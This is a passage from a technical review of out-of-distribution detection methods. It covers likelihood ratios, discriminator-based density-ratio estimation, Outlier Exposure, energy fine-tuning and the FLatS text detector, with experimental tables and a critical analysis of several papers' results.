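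Jin and colleagues had already tested the ratio in 2022, using a pretrained and a fine-tuned GPT-2, and found it inferior to their own method. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues respond that GPT-2 is very small by current standards and was trained on much less text. With Llama 2, the ratio beat their reproduction of Jin and colleagues' method, with an FPR95 of 2.9% against 14.5% on SNIPS. But Llama 2 differs from GPT-2 in both size and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference on the assistant requests. In spam tests, with models fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the larger model had a lower AUROC on three of four collections.

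The ratio is also unreliable for short questions. With MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio tended to rank general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD dataset as more in-distribution than maths problems, with an AUROC of 21.4%. The AUROC rose to 73.9% when the model wrote an answer and the ratio was computed for the answer given the question. For a legal model, this second version gave 39.2%, while the ratio for the answer alone gave 90.8%. An engineer would need examples of outliers to know which version to use.

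### Shared and separate errors

The main objection to this approach is that it requires two density estimates, either of which can be wrong. The useful difference between them is small. In the local-pixel experiment, it was 0.13 bits per value, for a CIFAR-10 image that took 3.12 bits per value to encode. An error of a few per cent in either likelihood could outweigh it.

Defenders reply that errors common to both models cancel. Suppose that each log-likelihood has an error with standard deviation σ, and that the two errors have correlation ρ. The error in the log ratio then has variance

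2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, the ratio's error is about 41% larger than a single model's. At a correlation of 0.5, the ratio's error equals a single model's, and at 0.95 it is about a third as large. The benefit of correlated errors is a reason to use the same architecture for both models and to fine-tune one from the other.

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested this by combining Glow with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. The AUROC figures below are for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

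| Model for p_in | No second model | General Glow as q | General PixelCNN++ as q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 8.8% | 93.9% | 16.6% |
| PixelCNN++ | 12.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% |

Dividing a Glow likelihood by a PixelCNN++ likelihood makes the detector nearly useless, which supports the reply, but dividing a PixelCNN++ likelihood by a Glow likelihood does no damage. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the failure to the general PixelCNN++ fitting CIFAR images much better than Glow does, with a smaller advantage on SVHN. This advantage lowers the scores of in-distribution images most when PixelCNN++ is in the denominator, and should raise them when it is in the numerator. Mismatched errors therefore don't always hurt, but they add a bias whose direction depends on the outliers.

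Taking the ratio can also cancel useful evidence. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which are improbable under both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. On one spam collection, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an FPR95 of 8.8% with the likelihood and 48.7% with the ratio. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the assumption that outliers are natural language. When they fine-tuned the denominator on actual spam, FPR95 fell to 0.0%.

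## The view that the ratio should be learned by a discriminator

Detection requires only the ratio of the two densities, but computing it from two density models introduces the errors of both. A fourth group of researchers therefore learn the ratio directly. They train a discriminator, a binary classifier that distinguishes the training data from auxiliary outliers, and use its output as the score. The result depends heavily on which outliers they train it on.

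### From classifier odds to a density ratio

Suppose a fraction π of the discriminator's training examples come from p_in and the rest from p_out. Let D(x) be the probability it gives that x is in-distribution. Around any input x, in-distribution examples occur in proportion to a = π·p_in(x) and outliers in proportion to b = (1 − π)·p_out(x). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log D(x) for an in-distribution example and −log(1 − D(x)) for an outlier, so the expected loss at x is

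−a·log D(x) − b·log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives a/D(x) = b/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

D(x)/(1 − D(x)) = a/b = (π/(1 − π)) · p_in(x)/p_out(x)

The left side is the classifier's odds. If the classifier minimises the expected loss, its odds equal the density ratio times a constant, so its logit is the log ratio plus a constant.

The ratio can be much simpler than either density. For the two Gaussians in the first section, the log ratio is 49.5x² − 2.3, so a classifier given x² has to learn only two numbers. A classifier also doesn't have to learn what the two densities share, such as the local smoothness of photographs.

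Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, point out a weakness of direct estimation, which is that the ratio may have no upper limit. In the Gaussian example it is already about 3 × 10²⁰ at x = 1. Their error bounds grow with the largest value of the ratio, so they estimate a relative ratio instead:

p_in(x) / (α·p_in(x) + (1 − α)·p_out(x))

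This never exceeds 1/α. With α = π it equals D(x)/π, so a discriminator's probability is already a bounded version of the ratio.

### An extra class with its logit fixed at zero

The same derivation shows when a classifier's energy score equals the log density ratio. Take a classifier with K ordinary classes, add one class for outliers, and fix the outlier logit at zero. The softmax probabilities then give

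P(outlier | x) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(f_k(x)))

where the sum runs over the K ordinary logits. The remaining probability belongs to the ordinary classes, so the odds of in-distribution against outlier are Σ exp(f_k(x)). The logarithm of this sum is the energy score S(x). If the classifier minimises the expected loss, then

S(x) = log(p_in(x)/p_out(x)) + log(π/(1 − π))

Fixing the outlier logit at zero does not restrict the probabilities a network can produce, because subtracting that logit from all K + 1 logits leaves every probability unchanged. If the outlier logit is left free, the log odds equal the energy score of the ordinary classes minus that logit.

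The extra class removes the arbitrary shift that makes an ordinary classifier's energy score hard to interpret. In the earlier example, the logits (5, 1, 0) and (9, 5, 4) gave identical class probabilities and the same loss. With an additional logit of zero, they give outlier probabilities of 0.65% and 0.012%, so their losses now differ. The probabilities of the three ordinary classes, given that the input is in-distribution, do not change. One set of logits can therefore supply both the label and the density ratio, although the ratio's denominator is the density of the outliers used in training.

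### When the two sets are too easy to separate

These results assume a classifier that has reached the minimum of its expected loss. In practice, when the two distributions barely overlap, a classifier can have a very low loss and still misestimate the ratio. Suppose p_in and p_out are normal with standard deviation 1 and centres at 0 and 20. At x = 0 the true log ratio is 200. A classifier that outputs a probability of 99.99% there has a log odds of only 9.2, yet its loss is about 0.0001, so further training can reduce the loss by almost nothing. Researchers call this problem the density chasm. A low loss also leaves the classifier's behaviour on other kinds of input largely undetermined.

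Bitterwolf and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. In theory, it ranks inputs exactly as the true density p_in does. Its loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Both it and the density models separated CIFAR-10 from the noise perfectly, but their AUROCs on photographs differed greatly.

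| AUROC, trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN (scenes) | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ likelihood | 7.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Variational autoencoder likelihood | 21.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Discriminator against noise | 71.2% | 34.7% | 100% |

Random draws of noise practically never look like photographs, so none of these models learns from them how to rank photographs.

Perturbed training images are closer to real ones, but they did not solve the problem. A discriminator trained against CIFAR-10 images with 10% of their pixels altered had an average AUROC of 58.8% over eight outlier sets. The ratio of two PixelCNN++ models, computed with the code and settings of Ren and colleagues, averaged 64.8%. On SVHN this ratio scored 12.6%, although they had reported 93.1%. The discrepancy is unexplained, but it is a reason to doubt the earlier figure.

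Small technical differences can also make the task too easy. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the outlier images were resized with a different interpolation method from the in-distribution images, a discriminator can reach 100% training accuracy by detecting that difference, and then fail on new outliers.

### Class ratio estimation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, propose replacing pairs of generative models with a discriminator. They call the stand-in outlier distribution the base distribution and sample from it in two ways. The first crops the training images at random and enlarges the crops to the original size, which keeps local texture but disturbs the overall layout. The second uses 300,000 web images from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing those from classes in CIFAR, LSUN or the scene collection Places.

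They also mix the training images into the outlier set, so that p_out is positive wherever p_in is. As the first section explained, this doesn't change the ideal ranking. It turns the target into the relative ratio of Yamada and colleagues. If a classifier drew its outliers uniformly from a pool of 300,000 web images and 50,000 CIFAR images, one outlier in seven would be a training image, and the ratio could not exceed 7.

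Finally, they add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every image. The noise spreads both distributions over all of pixel space, so the ratio exists for any input and the two sets overlap more. Both sets must receive the same noise, or the classifier could separate them by noise level alone. In a comparison over 1,000 epochs, the noise made AUROC considerably higher and more stable.

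The choice of base images made a large difference to AUROC.

| Training set | Outliers | Cropped training images | Web images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 54.7% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 37.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 58.3% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 47.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 95.0% | 83.8% |
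| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 38.5% | 90.5% |

When the training set is CIFAR-10, crops produce a detector that ranks scenes as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 images, while web images produce an excellent detector. When it is CIFAR-100, crops do better than web images on both the same scenes and house numbers (SVHN). Someone who tested only on SVHN would have concluded that crops are at least as good as web images.

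Zhang and colleagues suspect that crops don't cover the full range of images with realistic local texture. The local-pixel model in the previous section is based on nearly the same assumption about outliers, and its ratio reached 94.9% on CelebA, compared with 58.3% for the discriminator trained on crops. So learning a ratio directly is not always better than modelling both densities.

With web images, the discriminator had a higher AUROC than Schirrmeister and colleagues' ratio of two Glow models on all six pairs where both have results, including 85.9% against 66.8% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ratio of two PixelCNN++ models had a higher AUROC than the discriminator on two pairs with CIFAR-100 as the training set, at 90.0% on SVHN and 87.6% on LSUN. The comparison isn't exact, because the discriminator and the ratios used different selections of web images, but the discriminator needed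 only one network and no generative model.

### Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning

Most classifiers already have labelled training data, and several methods add auxiliary outliers to the ordinary training of such a classifier. The best known is Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced. It trains the classifier to predict the correct label for in-distribution images and equal probabilities for all K classes on outliers. The loss is

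cross-entropy with the true label (in-distribution) + λ · cross-entropy with 1/K for every class (outliers)

The weight λ sets the importance of the outliers. At test time, the detector uses ordinary softmax confidence as its score.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what this loss teaches an ideal classifier. At an input that might belong to either set, the best prediction is an average of the two targets, weighted by how likely each set is:

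p(k | x) = P(in | x) · p(k | x, in) + (1 − P(in | x)) / K

Here P(in | x) is what a discriminator estimates, and p(k | x, in) is what an ordinary classifier estimates. Write q for P(in | x) and m for the largest p(k | x, in). Many methods that train on outliers then use one of three scores:

- s1 = q
- s2 = q·m
- s3 = q·(m − 1/K) + 1/K

A discriminator gives s1, and Outlier Exposure gives s3. A network with an extra outlier class can give either s1, by adding up the probabilities of the ordinary classes, or s2, by taking the largest of them. If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, s1 is optimal because it increases with the density ratio. Both s2 and s3 also use the classifier's confidence, so they depend less on the choice of training outliers.

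The scores can rank the same inputs differently. The following example has ten classes.

| Input | q | m | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Input A probably belongs to the training distribution, but its class is unclear. It ranks first under s1, second under s2 and last under s3. Subtracting 1/K makes s3 depend more on the classifier than s2 does.

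This emphasis can make Outlier Exposure fail completely. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same everywhere, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is 1/K for each of the K countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to predict 1/K for those too, so the common side of a coin and a poker chip get the same score, although they are easy to tell apart. A discriminator can separate them, and so can the score s2, which is about 1/K for the coin and near zero for the chip.

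Energy fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues proposed along with the energy score, changes the score directly. It continues training an existing classifier with two added penalties, which use a high target a and a low target b for the energy score S. An in-distribution image is penalized by (a − S)² if S is below a, and an outlier by (S − b)² if S is above b. Scores beyond these targets incur no penalty, so training does not push them apart indefinitely.

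Between the targets, the expected penalty at an input is q·(a − S)² + (1 − q)·(S − b)². It is smallest at

S = b + q·(a − b)

The ideal score therefore increases linearly with q and ranks inputs exactly as s1 does. Energy fine-tuning doesn't interfere with classification, because it stores the discriminator's output in the shift that ordinary training leaves arbitrary.

### Experiments with the same network and outliers

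The theory predicts that these methods behave alike when they use the same outliers and the same kind of score. To test this, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them all with the same network design and used nearly nine million OpenImages photographs as outliers. They tested on seven other outlier sets: SVHN, LSUN classrooms, uniform noise, smoothed noise, CIFAR-100, Tiny Images and CelebA. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the training set.

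| Training method | Score | Mean of seven sets | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | confidence | 53.0% | 60.4% | 47.9% |
| Energy fine-tuning | s1 | 18.6% | 65.6% | 10.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | s3 | 15.2% | 54.1% | 9.6% |
| Extra outlier class | s1 | 18.8% | 72.0% | 2.4% |
| Extra outlier class | s2 | 16.5% | 55.2% | 7.5% |
| Separate discriminator | s1 | 23.5% | 83.8% | 6.2% |
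| Discriminator sharing a network with the classifier | s1 | 19.6% | 77.5% | 4.7% |
| Discriminator sharing a network with the classifier | s2 | 16.0% | 58.8% | 8.6% |

Training on outliers greatly reduced the mean with every method. The choice of score had more influence than the training objective. The three methods that include the classifier's confidence have means between 15% and 17%, although their losses look quite different. Over five random seeds, the mean was 15.5% (standard deviation 0.3 points) for Outlier Exposure and 16.0% (standard deviation 0.6 points) for the extra class with s2. The extra class with s1 had a mean of 19.2%, so the difference between s1 and s2 is too large to be random variation in training.

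The methods help little with near outliers. The mean doesn't show this because more than half of the sets in it are easy ones (scenes, noise images and faces), from which most of the methods accept almost no images. Against CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure lowers FPR95 by only 6 points compared with a plain classifier, and every detector that uses s1 raises it.

The separate discriminator shows why this can happen. It accepted none of the OpenImages test photographs, to two decimal places, so it had solved its training task almost perfectly. Yet it accepted 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images, probably because it had learned what distinguishes CIFAR pictures in general, including those in CIFAR-100, from OpenImages. A classifier's confidence adds information about the ten classes, which is needed to reject CIFAR-100 images.

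The trade-off is sharper when the training set is CIFAR-100. The extra class with s1 had a mean FPR95 of 31.1%, compared with 33.3% for s2, mainly because it accepted far fewer house numbers (11.6% against 37.1%). But it accepted 93.9% of CIFAR-10 images, close to the 95% expected from random guessing. Outlier Exposure accepted 84.6% of them, and the plain classifier 80.6%. None of the methods trained on OpenImages improved on the plain classifier for these near outliers.

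Sharing a network between the discriminator and the classifier helped both. The discriminator's mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 23.5% to 19.6%. With the classifier's own confidence as the score, the mean fell from 53.0% to 29.3%. The classifier's loss contained no outliers, so the shared layers must have transferred something useful from the discriminator. This result varied more between seeds than the others.

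A discriminator can also learn from unlabelled in-distribution data. When only one in ten CIFAR-10 images had a label, Outlier Exposure could use only those images and had a mean FPR95 of 86.4%, compared with 28.4% for a shared discriminator that used all the images.

Raising λ, the weight of the outliers, from 0.1 to 1 in Outlier Exposure lowered mean FPR95 from 52.4% to 35.0% on CIFAR-100 but made little difference on CIFAR-10. Outlier Exposure, the extra class and the shared discriminator all had means between 18% and 20% across five combinations of training set and auxiliary outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that no choice is clearly best, but recommend s2 with an extra class or a shared discriminator as the safest option when little is known about future outliers.

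### Changing the training outliers

Changing the outlier collection had a larger effect than changing the method. With Tiny Images in place of OpenImages, Outlier Exposure's mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 8.3%, and its FPR95 against CIFAR-100 fell from 54.1% to 26.1%. The shared discriminator, scored with s1, improved even more against CIFAR-100, from 77.5% to 24.7%. The two sets of experiments also differ in some training details and in one of the test sets. A likely reason for the improvement is that the makers of both CIFAR collections took their pictures from Tiny Images. The training outliers therefore have the same style as the in-distribution images, and many show the kinds of object in CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves, but not every picture of those classes.

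They also tried a deliberately narrow set of training outliers, the house numbers of SVHN. Every method that trained on them accepted at most 0.03% of SVHN test images, but the results on seven other sets were far worse.

| FPR95, CIFAR-10 with SVHN as training outliers | Mean of seven sets | Uniform noise | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, no outliers | 66.4% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| Outlier Exposure (s3) | 63.7% | 92.0% | 60.6% |
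| Extra class, s1 | 54.3% | 100% | 55.2% |
| Extra class, s2 | 63.0% | 98.5% | 62.3% |
| Shared discriminator, s1 | 73.0% | 100% | 77.0% |
| Shared discriminator, s2 | 46.3% | 0.0% | 60.8% |

The discriminator accepted every image of random noise because it had learned only to recognise house numbers, which noise doesn't resemble. Its mean is worse than that of a classifier trained without outliers. Combining it with the classifier's confidence helped a great deal here, which supports the case for s2.

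The ranking of the other methods is less certain. Most of the gap between the two detectors that use s2 comes from uniform noise, since one accepts almost all of it and the other accepts none. With the extra class, s1 has a better mean FPR95 than s2 but a worse mean AUROC (83.6% against 89.6%). These results fit the idea that the training outliers leave much of the detector's behaviour undetermined.

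### Two comparisons of energy fine-tuning with Outlier Exposure

Liu and colleagues instead found that their energy fine-tuning worked better than Outlier Exposure. Its average FPR95 was 3.32% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.53% for Outlier Exposure, and 47.55% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.10%. In the OpenImages experiment, however, energy fine-tuning did worse on CIFAR-10, at 18.6% against 15.2%.

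Much of the disagreement comes from the test sets. Liu and colleagues used textures, house numbers and four sets of scenes, with no near outliers such as CIFAR-100. In the OpenImages experiment, CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images account for nearly all of energy fine-tuning's disadvantage. A score that ignores the classifier's confidence should do badly on these two datasets.

The training also differed. Liu and colleagues used Tiny Images as outliers and, for both methods, fine-tuned an existing classifier for ten epochs. They chose the energy targets that gave the lowest FPR95 on a validation set. Bitterwolf and colleagues fine-tuned the energy model for ten epochs on OpenImages but trained Outlier Exposure from scratch for a hundred.

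Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested Liu and colleagues' released energy models alongside published Outlier Exposure models, which allows a direct comparison. Both sets of models had been trained on Tiny Images. Mean FPR95 for CIFAR-10 was 9.0% with energy fine-tuning and 8.3% with Outlier Exposure. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 33.0% and 34.9%, respectively.

Both papers test CIFAR-10 models on SVHN. Liu and colleagues report 1.04% for energy fine-tuning and 4.36% for Outlier Exposure. The later test of the released models found 1.58% for energy fine-tuning and 1.96% for Outlier Exposure. The energy results are similar, but the published Outlier Exposure model did much better than the fine-tuned version that Liu and colleagues tested. The large advantage they found for energy fine-tuning therefore seems to depend partly on a weak version of Outlier Exposure. On far outliers, both methods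 clearly beat a detector trained without outliers, but the evidence doesn't establish that either loss is generally better.

### Newer ratio estimators

Recent work returns to the density chasm. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* avoids comparing the two distributions directly. It constructs a gradual path of distributions p_t that starts at the outliers (t = 0) and ends at the training data (t = 1). Neighbouring distributions on the path overlap heavily, so the change from one to the next is easier to learn. Adding up the changes gives the log ratio:

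log p_in(x) − log p_out(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂ₜ log p_t(x) dt

Earlier estimators of this kind train a network to predict the rate of change at each t, then evaluate the network many times along the path. The new method writes the rate as Σ h_k(x)·g_k(t), where each g_k is a fixed function of t with a known integral G_k. The network computes the coefficients h_k(x) only once, and the log ratio is Σ h_k(x)·G_k.

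With CIFAR-10 as the training set and 300,000 Tiny Images as outliers, the method reached an AUROC of 89% overall, 86% on near outliers and 92% on far ones. Evaluation took about 37 seconds, compared with more than 283 seconds for earlier path-based estimators, and the method's accuracy matched the better of them. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, AUROC on near outliers was only 61%.

In the same comparison, discriminators trained with logistic and similar losses stayed below 60% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues, however, obtained 85.9% against CIFAR-100 and 98.2% against SVHN with an ordinary binary classifier and a similar selection of web images. They trained a larger network, added noise and mixed in-distribution images into the outlier set. Such details can evidently matter as much as the choice of estimator, so the lower scores are not strong evidence against ordinary discriminators.

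*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* addresses a discriminator's overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The task is to find unknown objects in photographs taken from cars. A segmentation model, which labels each pixel as road, car or another known class, stays unchanged. A small binary classifier takes the model's features for each pixel and learns to separate ordinary pixels from those of objects pasted in from another dataset.

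An ordinary classifier would compute a positive number for each answer, e_out and e_in, and use e_out/e_in as the odds. The new method treats these numbers as amounts of evidence and adds 1 to each:

odds of outlier = (e_out + 1)/(e_in + 1)

Suppose a pixel resembles nothing in the training set, and the evidence is 0.01 for an outlier and 0.0001 against. The ordinary odds would be 100 to 1, even though there is little evidence either way. Adding one to each amount reduces the odds to about 1.01 to 1, but makes little difference when there is plenty of evidence. The training loss also penalises evidence for the wrong answer, which is meant to reduce false alarms on known but rare objects, such as bicycles.

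Across five datasets of driving scenes, the method had an average false positive rate of 2.5%, the lowest among the methods compared, and an average precision of 90.91%. It consistently outperformed a standard ratio estimator without the evidence term. The false positive rate is not comparable with those in the image results above, because outliers are the positive class here.

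## Whether adding an outlier density to an existing detector lowers its false-positive rate

The methods in the last two sections fit new density models or train a network on auxiliary outliers. An engineer who already has a working detector may prefer a smaller change, which is to keep its score and subtract a second score computed on auxiliary outliers:

new score(x) = S_in(x) − w·S_out(x)

The new score is S_in − w·S_out, where S_in is high for inputs that resemble the training data, S_out is high for inputs that resemble the auxiliary outliers, and w sets their relative weight. The network stays unchanged. If both scores were accurate log-densities, the right weight would be 1 and the new score would be the log density ratio. Most detectors produce only an increasing function of a density, so w has to be chosen.

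Setting the weight w to zero gives back the original detector, so the best possible weight cannot raise the error. In practice, the weight and the auxiliary outliers must be chosen in advance, and they may or may not lower the error on unseen outliers.

### FLatS on four sets of user requests

Lin and Gu built the best-known test of this idea for text. Their method, FLatS (short for "feature-based likelihood ratio score"), uses the kNN distance for both terms. Let r_in be the distance from an input's feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training texts, and r_aux the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among texts from English Wikipedia. With the sign converted so that higher means more in-distribution,

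FLatS(x) = α·r_aux − r_in

An input scores high if it is close to the training texts and far from Wikipedia.

Lin and Gu took the features from RoBERTa, which they first fine-tuned for five epochs to classify user requests. They set k to 10 and α to 0.5, and averaged results over five random seeds. The four datasets were CLINC150, ROSTD, SNIPS and Banking77. Banking77 contains queries to a bank, and they used 50 kinds of query as in-distribution data and others as outliers.

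| FPR95 | CLINC150 | ROSTD | Banking77 | SNIPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 15.76% | 52.53% | 51.02% | 40.64% | 39.99% |
| Mahalanobis | 12.26% | 1.06% | 41.54% | 13.82% | 17.17% |
| kNN | 13.50% | 0.71% | 42.04% | 13.38% | 17.41% |
| FLatS | 9.90% | 0.21% | 40.02% | 9.62% | 14.94% |

The averages in the table follow from the figures for each dataset. Lin and Gu's text gives 17.71% for kNN and 17.41% for Mahalanobis, which don't match their results.

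FLatS had the lowest FPR95 of the ten detectors tested on every dataset. Adding the Wikipedia term to kNN lowered the average FPR95 by about 2.5 points. The improvement was small on Banking77, where FLatS still accepted two in five outliers as in-distribution. AUROC rose by 0.3 points or less on CLINC150 and ROSTD, by 1.1 points on Banking77 and by 3.5 points on SNIPS.

Lin and Gu argue that earlier ratio methods, such as the one by Ren and colleagues, are not principled because their denominators are not the true outlier density. But their own method, FLatS, also uses a stand-in for that density, since Wikipedia text is not distributed like unexpected bank queries. Elsewhere they describe the earlier methods as special cases of FLatS with a different stand-in, which is more accurate.

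### Adding the Wikipedia term to other detectors

Lin and Gu also claim that FLatS is a general framework for improving other detectors. They tested this in two ways, both on CLINC150.

In the first test, they replaced the training term with each baseline's score in turn, including softmax confidence, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance, and kept the kNN distance to Wikipedia as the outlier term. Average FPR95 fell for every baseline. In the second, they estimated each term with a constant, the Mahalanobis distance or the kNN distance. Either distance worked better as the outlier term than a constant, which corresponds to Bishop's assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed.

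The first result is the strongest evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on one detector. However, all nine baselines were tested on a single dataset, CLINC150, and a stand-in that suits its outliers will tend to help every detector tested on it. Improving one baseline on nine datasets would therefore be much stronger evidence.

The baselines also have very different scales. A kNN distance between normalised vectors can't exceed 2, so multiplying it by 0.5 gives a term between 0 and 1. An energy score can vary by ten or more across inputs, so a term that small would hardly change how the score ranks them. The weights must therefore have mattered in the first test, but Lin and Gu don't report them.

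### The choice of weight and the size of the gains

Lin and Gu chose α for FLatS from five values between 0.1 and 2.0. They don't say, in the paper or in the instructions published with their code, what data they used to compare the values. If they used the test outliers, FLatS had an advantage that kNN and Mahalanobis lacked. The advantage would be limited, because they tried only five values and used the same one for all four datasets. It could still account for part of a gain of two or three points.

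Another uncertainty concerns the number of test outliers, and it depends on which class FPR95 counts. The reported figures suggest that FPR95 is a share of outliers, although a formula in the paper's appendix treats outliers as the positive class, which would make it a share of in-distribution inputs. CLINC150 has 1,000 test outliers, so a share of them averaged over five runs must be a multiple of 0.02 percentage points. All ten FPR95 figures for CLINC150 are such multiples, which would be an unlikely coincidence if Lin and Gu had counted the 4,500 in-distribution test inputs instead.

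On that reading, the number of accepted outliers in CLINC150 fell from 135 to 99 out of 1,000. In ROSTD, it fell from about 22 to six or seven out of 3,090. In SNIPS, which has only 187 test outliers, it fell from 25 to 18.

Whether a difference of seven outliers is meaningful depends on how many outliers the two detectors disagree on. If they disagreed on only those seven, and each disagreement were equally likely to favour either detector, all seven would favour the same one about 1.6% of the time. If FLatS instead caught 12 outliers that kNN missed and missed 5 that kNN caught, the difference would still be seven, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The standard deviation over seeds doesn't resolve this, because it measures variation between training runs on the same test outliers.

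Nine of the ten SNIPS figures are also within about 0.01 points of a whole number of outliers out of 187. An average over five runs should usually fall between whole numbers, so it is unclear how Lin and Gu averaged them. The CLINC150 result is the most convincing of the four because its gain is large compared with both kinds of variation.

### The difference between two distances is not a log-ratio

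Lin and Gu derive FLatS from energy-based models. They write p_in(x) = exp(−E_in(x))/Z₁ and p_out(x) = exp(−E_out(x))/Z₂, so the log density ratio is E_out − E_in plus a constant. They use the kNN distances as the two energies, arguing that energies don't need to be normalised.

The last step doesn't follow. Leaving out Z is harmless, but the energy must still equal −log p up to a constant. By the kNN density formula given earlier, −log p is a constant plus (m − 1)·log r, where m is the number of features, so the energy should be proportional to the logarithm of the distance. Using the distance itself would not affect a detector with one term, but it can change the ranking when two terms are combined.

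With the correct energies, the log density ratio becomes

log p_in(x) − log p_out(x) = (m − 1)·log(r_aux/r_in) + constant

The ranking then depends only on the ratio of the two distances. FLatS uses a weighted difference, which can rank inputs in the opposite order.

| | Distance to training texts | Distance to Wikipedia | Quotient r_aux/r_in | FLatS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.15 |
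| Input B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.50 | −0.20 |

Input A is more likely to be an outlier according to the quotient, because it is nearly as close to Wikipedia as to the training texts, but input B is more likely to be one according to the FLatS score. The two rankings differ when α is below about 0.57 and are the same when it is above.

The difference can still be a reasonable approximation. If the distances vary only slightly around typical values R_in and R_aux, each logarithm is nearly a straight line, and the quotient gives almost the same ranking as

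(R_in/R_aux)·r_aux − r_in

This is the FLatS score with α = R_in/R_aux. An α of 0.5 would suit data in which inputs are typically twice as far from Wikipedia as from the training texts. The approximation gets worse as distances vary more, and outliers are inputs whose distance to the training data is unusual.

The quotient has no weight to tune, so it avoids the question of which data Lin and Gu used to choose α. It is also less sensitive to the number of stored Wikipedia texts, which they don't report. In the density formula, storing more texts shrinks every r_aux by the same factor, which leaves the ranking by quotient unchanged but reduces the influence of the Wikipedia term in the difference. Lin and Gu don't test the quotient, so their results don't show whether it would detect outliers better. The density formula behind it is also only approximate for real features.

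The Mahalanobis version in the second test is closer to the theory. If the features are normally distributed, the squared Mahalanobis distance equals −2·log p plus a constant, so subtracting one squared distance from another with equal weights gives a log-ratio, apart from the nearest-class approximation.

### Combining scores without an outlier density

Even if the improvement is real, it may come from combining two scores rather than from information about outliers. Two imperfect scores often work better together than either does alone, because their errors partly cancel.

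For example, suppose a score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and has mean 2 for in-distribution inputs and 0 for outliers. Its FPR95 is 36%. Suppose a second score has the same two distributions and independent errors, but contains no new kind of information and no model of outliers. The sum of the two scores has means of 4 and 0, while its standard deviation rises only to 1.41, so FPR95 falls to 12%.

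Lin and Gu's experiments don't rule this out. They report kNN and Mahalanobis separately, but omit a natural control, a weighted sum of the two. If that sum also reached a false-positive rate of about 10% on CLINC150, the improvement would not require Wikipedia.

Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, show how large such gains can be for images. They combined up to four scores at a time from a pool of 28 post-hoc scores, none of which uses an outlier density. They tried four ways of combining them. The simplest is a majority vote, and another estimates the joint distribution of the scores on in-distribution data and flags inputs whose scores lie far out in it. With each, they used three procedures to search for a good set of scores, giving twelve results per benchmark.

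| AUROC | Best single score | Twelve combinations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7% | 90.2–91.1% | −0.5 to +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3% | 95.6–96.8% | +2.3 to +3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4% | 80.3–82.2% | −0.1 to +1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6% | 88.0–90.7% | +1.4 to +4.1 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8% | 83.8–88.3% | 0.0 to +4.5 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0% | 94.2–95.8% | +1.2 to +2.8 |

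FLatS raises AUROC over kNN by 0.2 to 3.5 points, which is within the range of these results. Combining scores can therefore produce gains of that size without an outlier term.

However, Novello and colleagues worked with images and don't give FPR95 for these combinations. They also chose each set of scores by its AUROC on half of the benchmark's outliers and tested it on the other half, so they used information about the outliers to choose the sets, though not to compute the scores. When they chose sets using separate auxiliary outliers instead, many still offered a better trade-off between near and far outliers than any single score. The gains also vary a great deal. Combining scores made almost no difference on near outliers for CIFAR-10, so adding a second term doesn't always help.

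### Continual learning, where the outliers are known

Adding an outlier density to an existing detector should work best when that density is known rather than guessed. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) found a setting where it is nearly known. Haowei Lin is also the first author of the FLatS paper.

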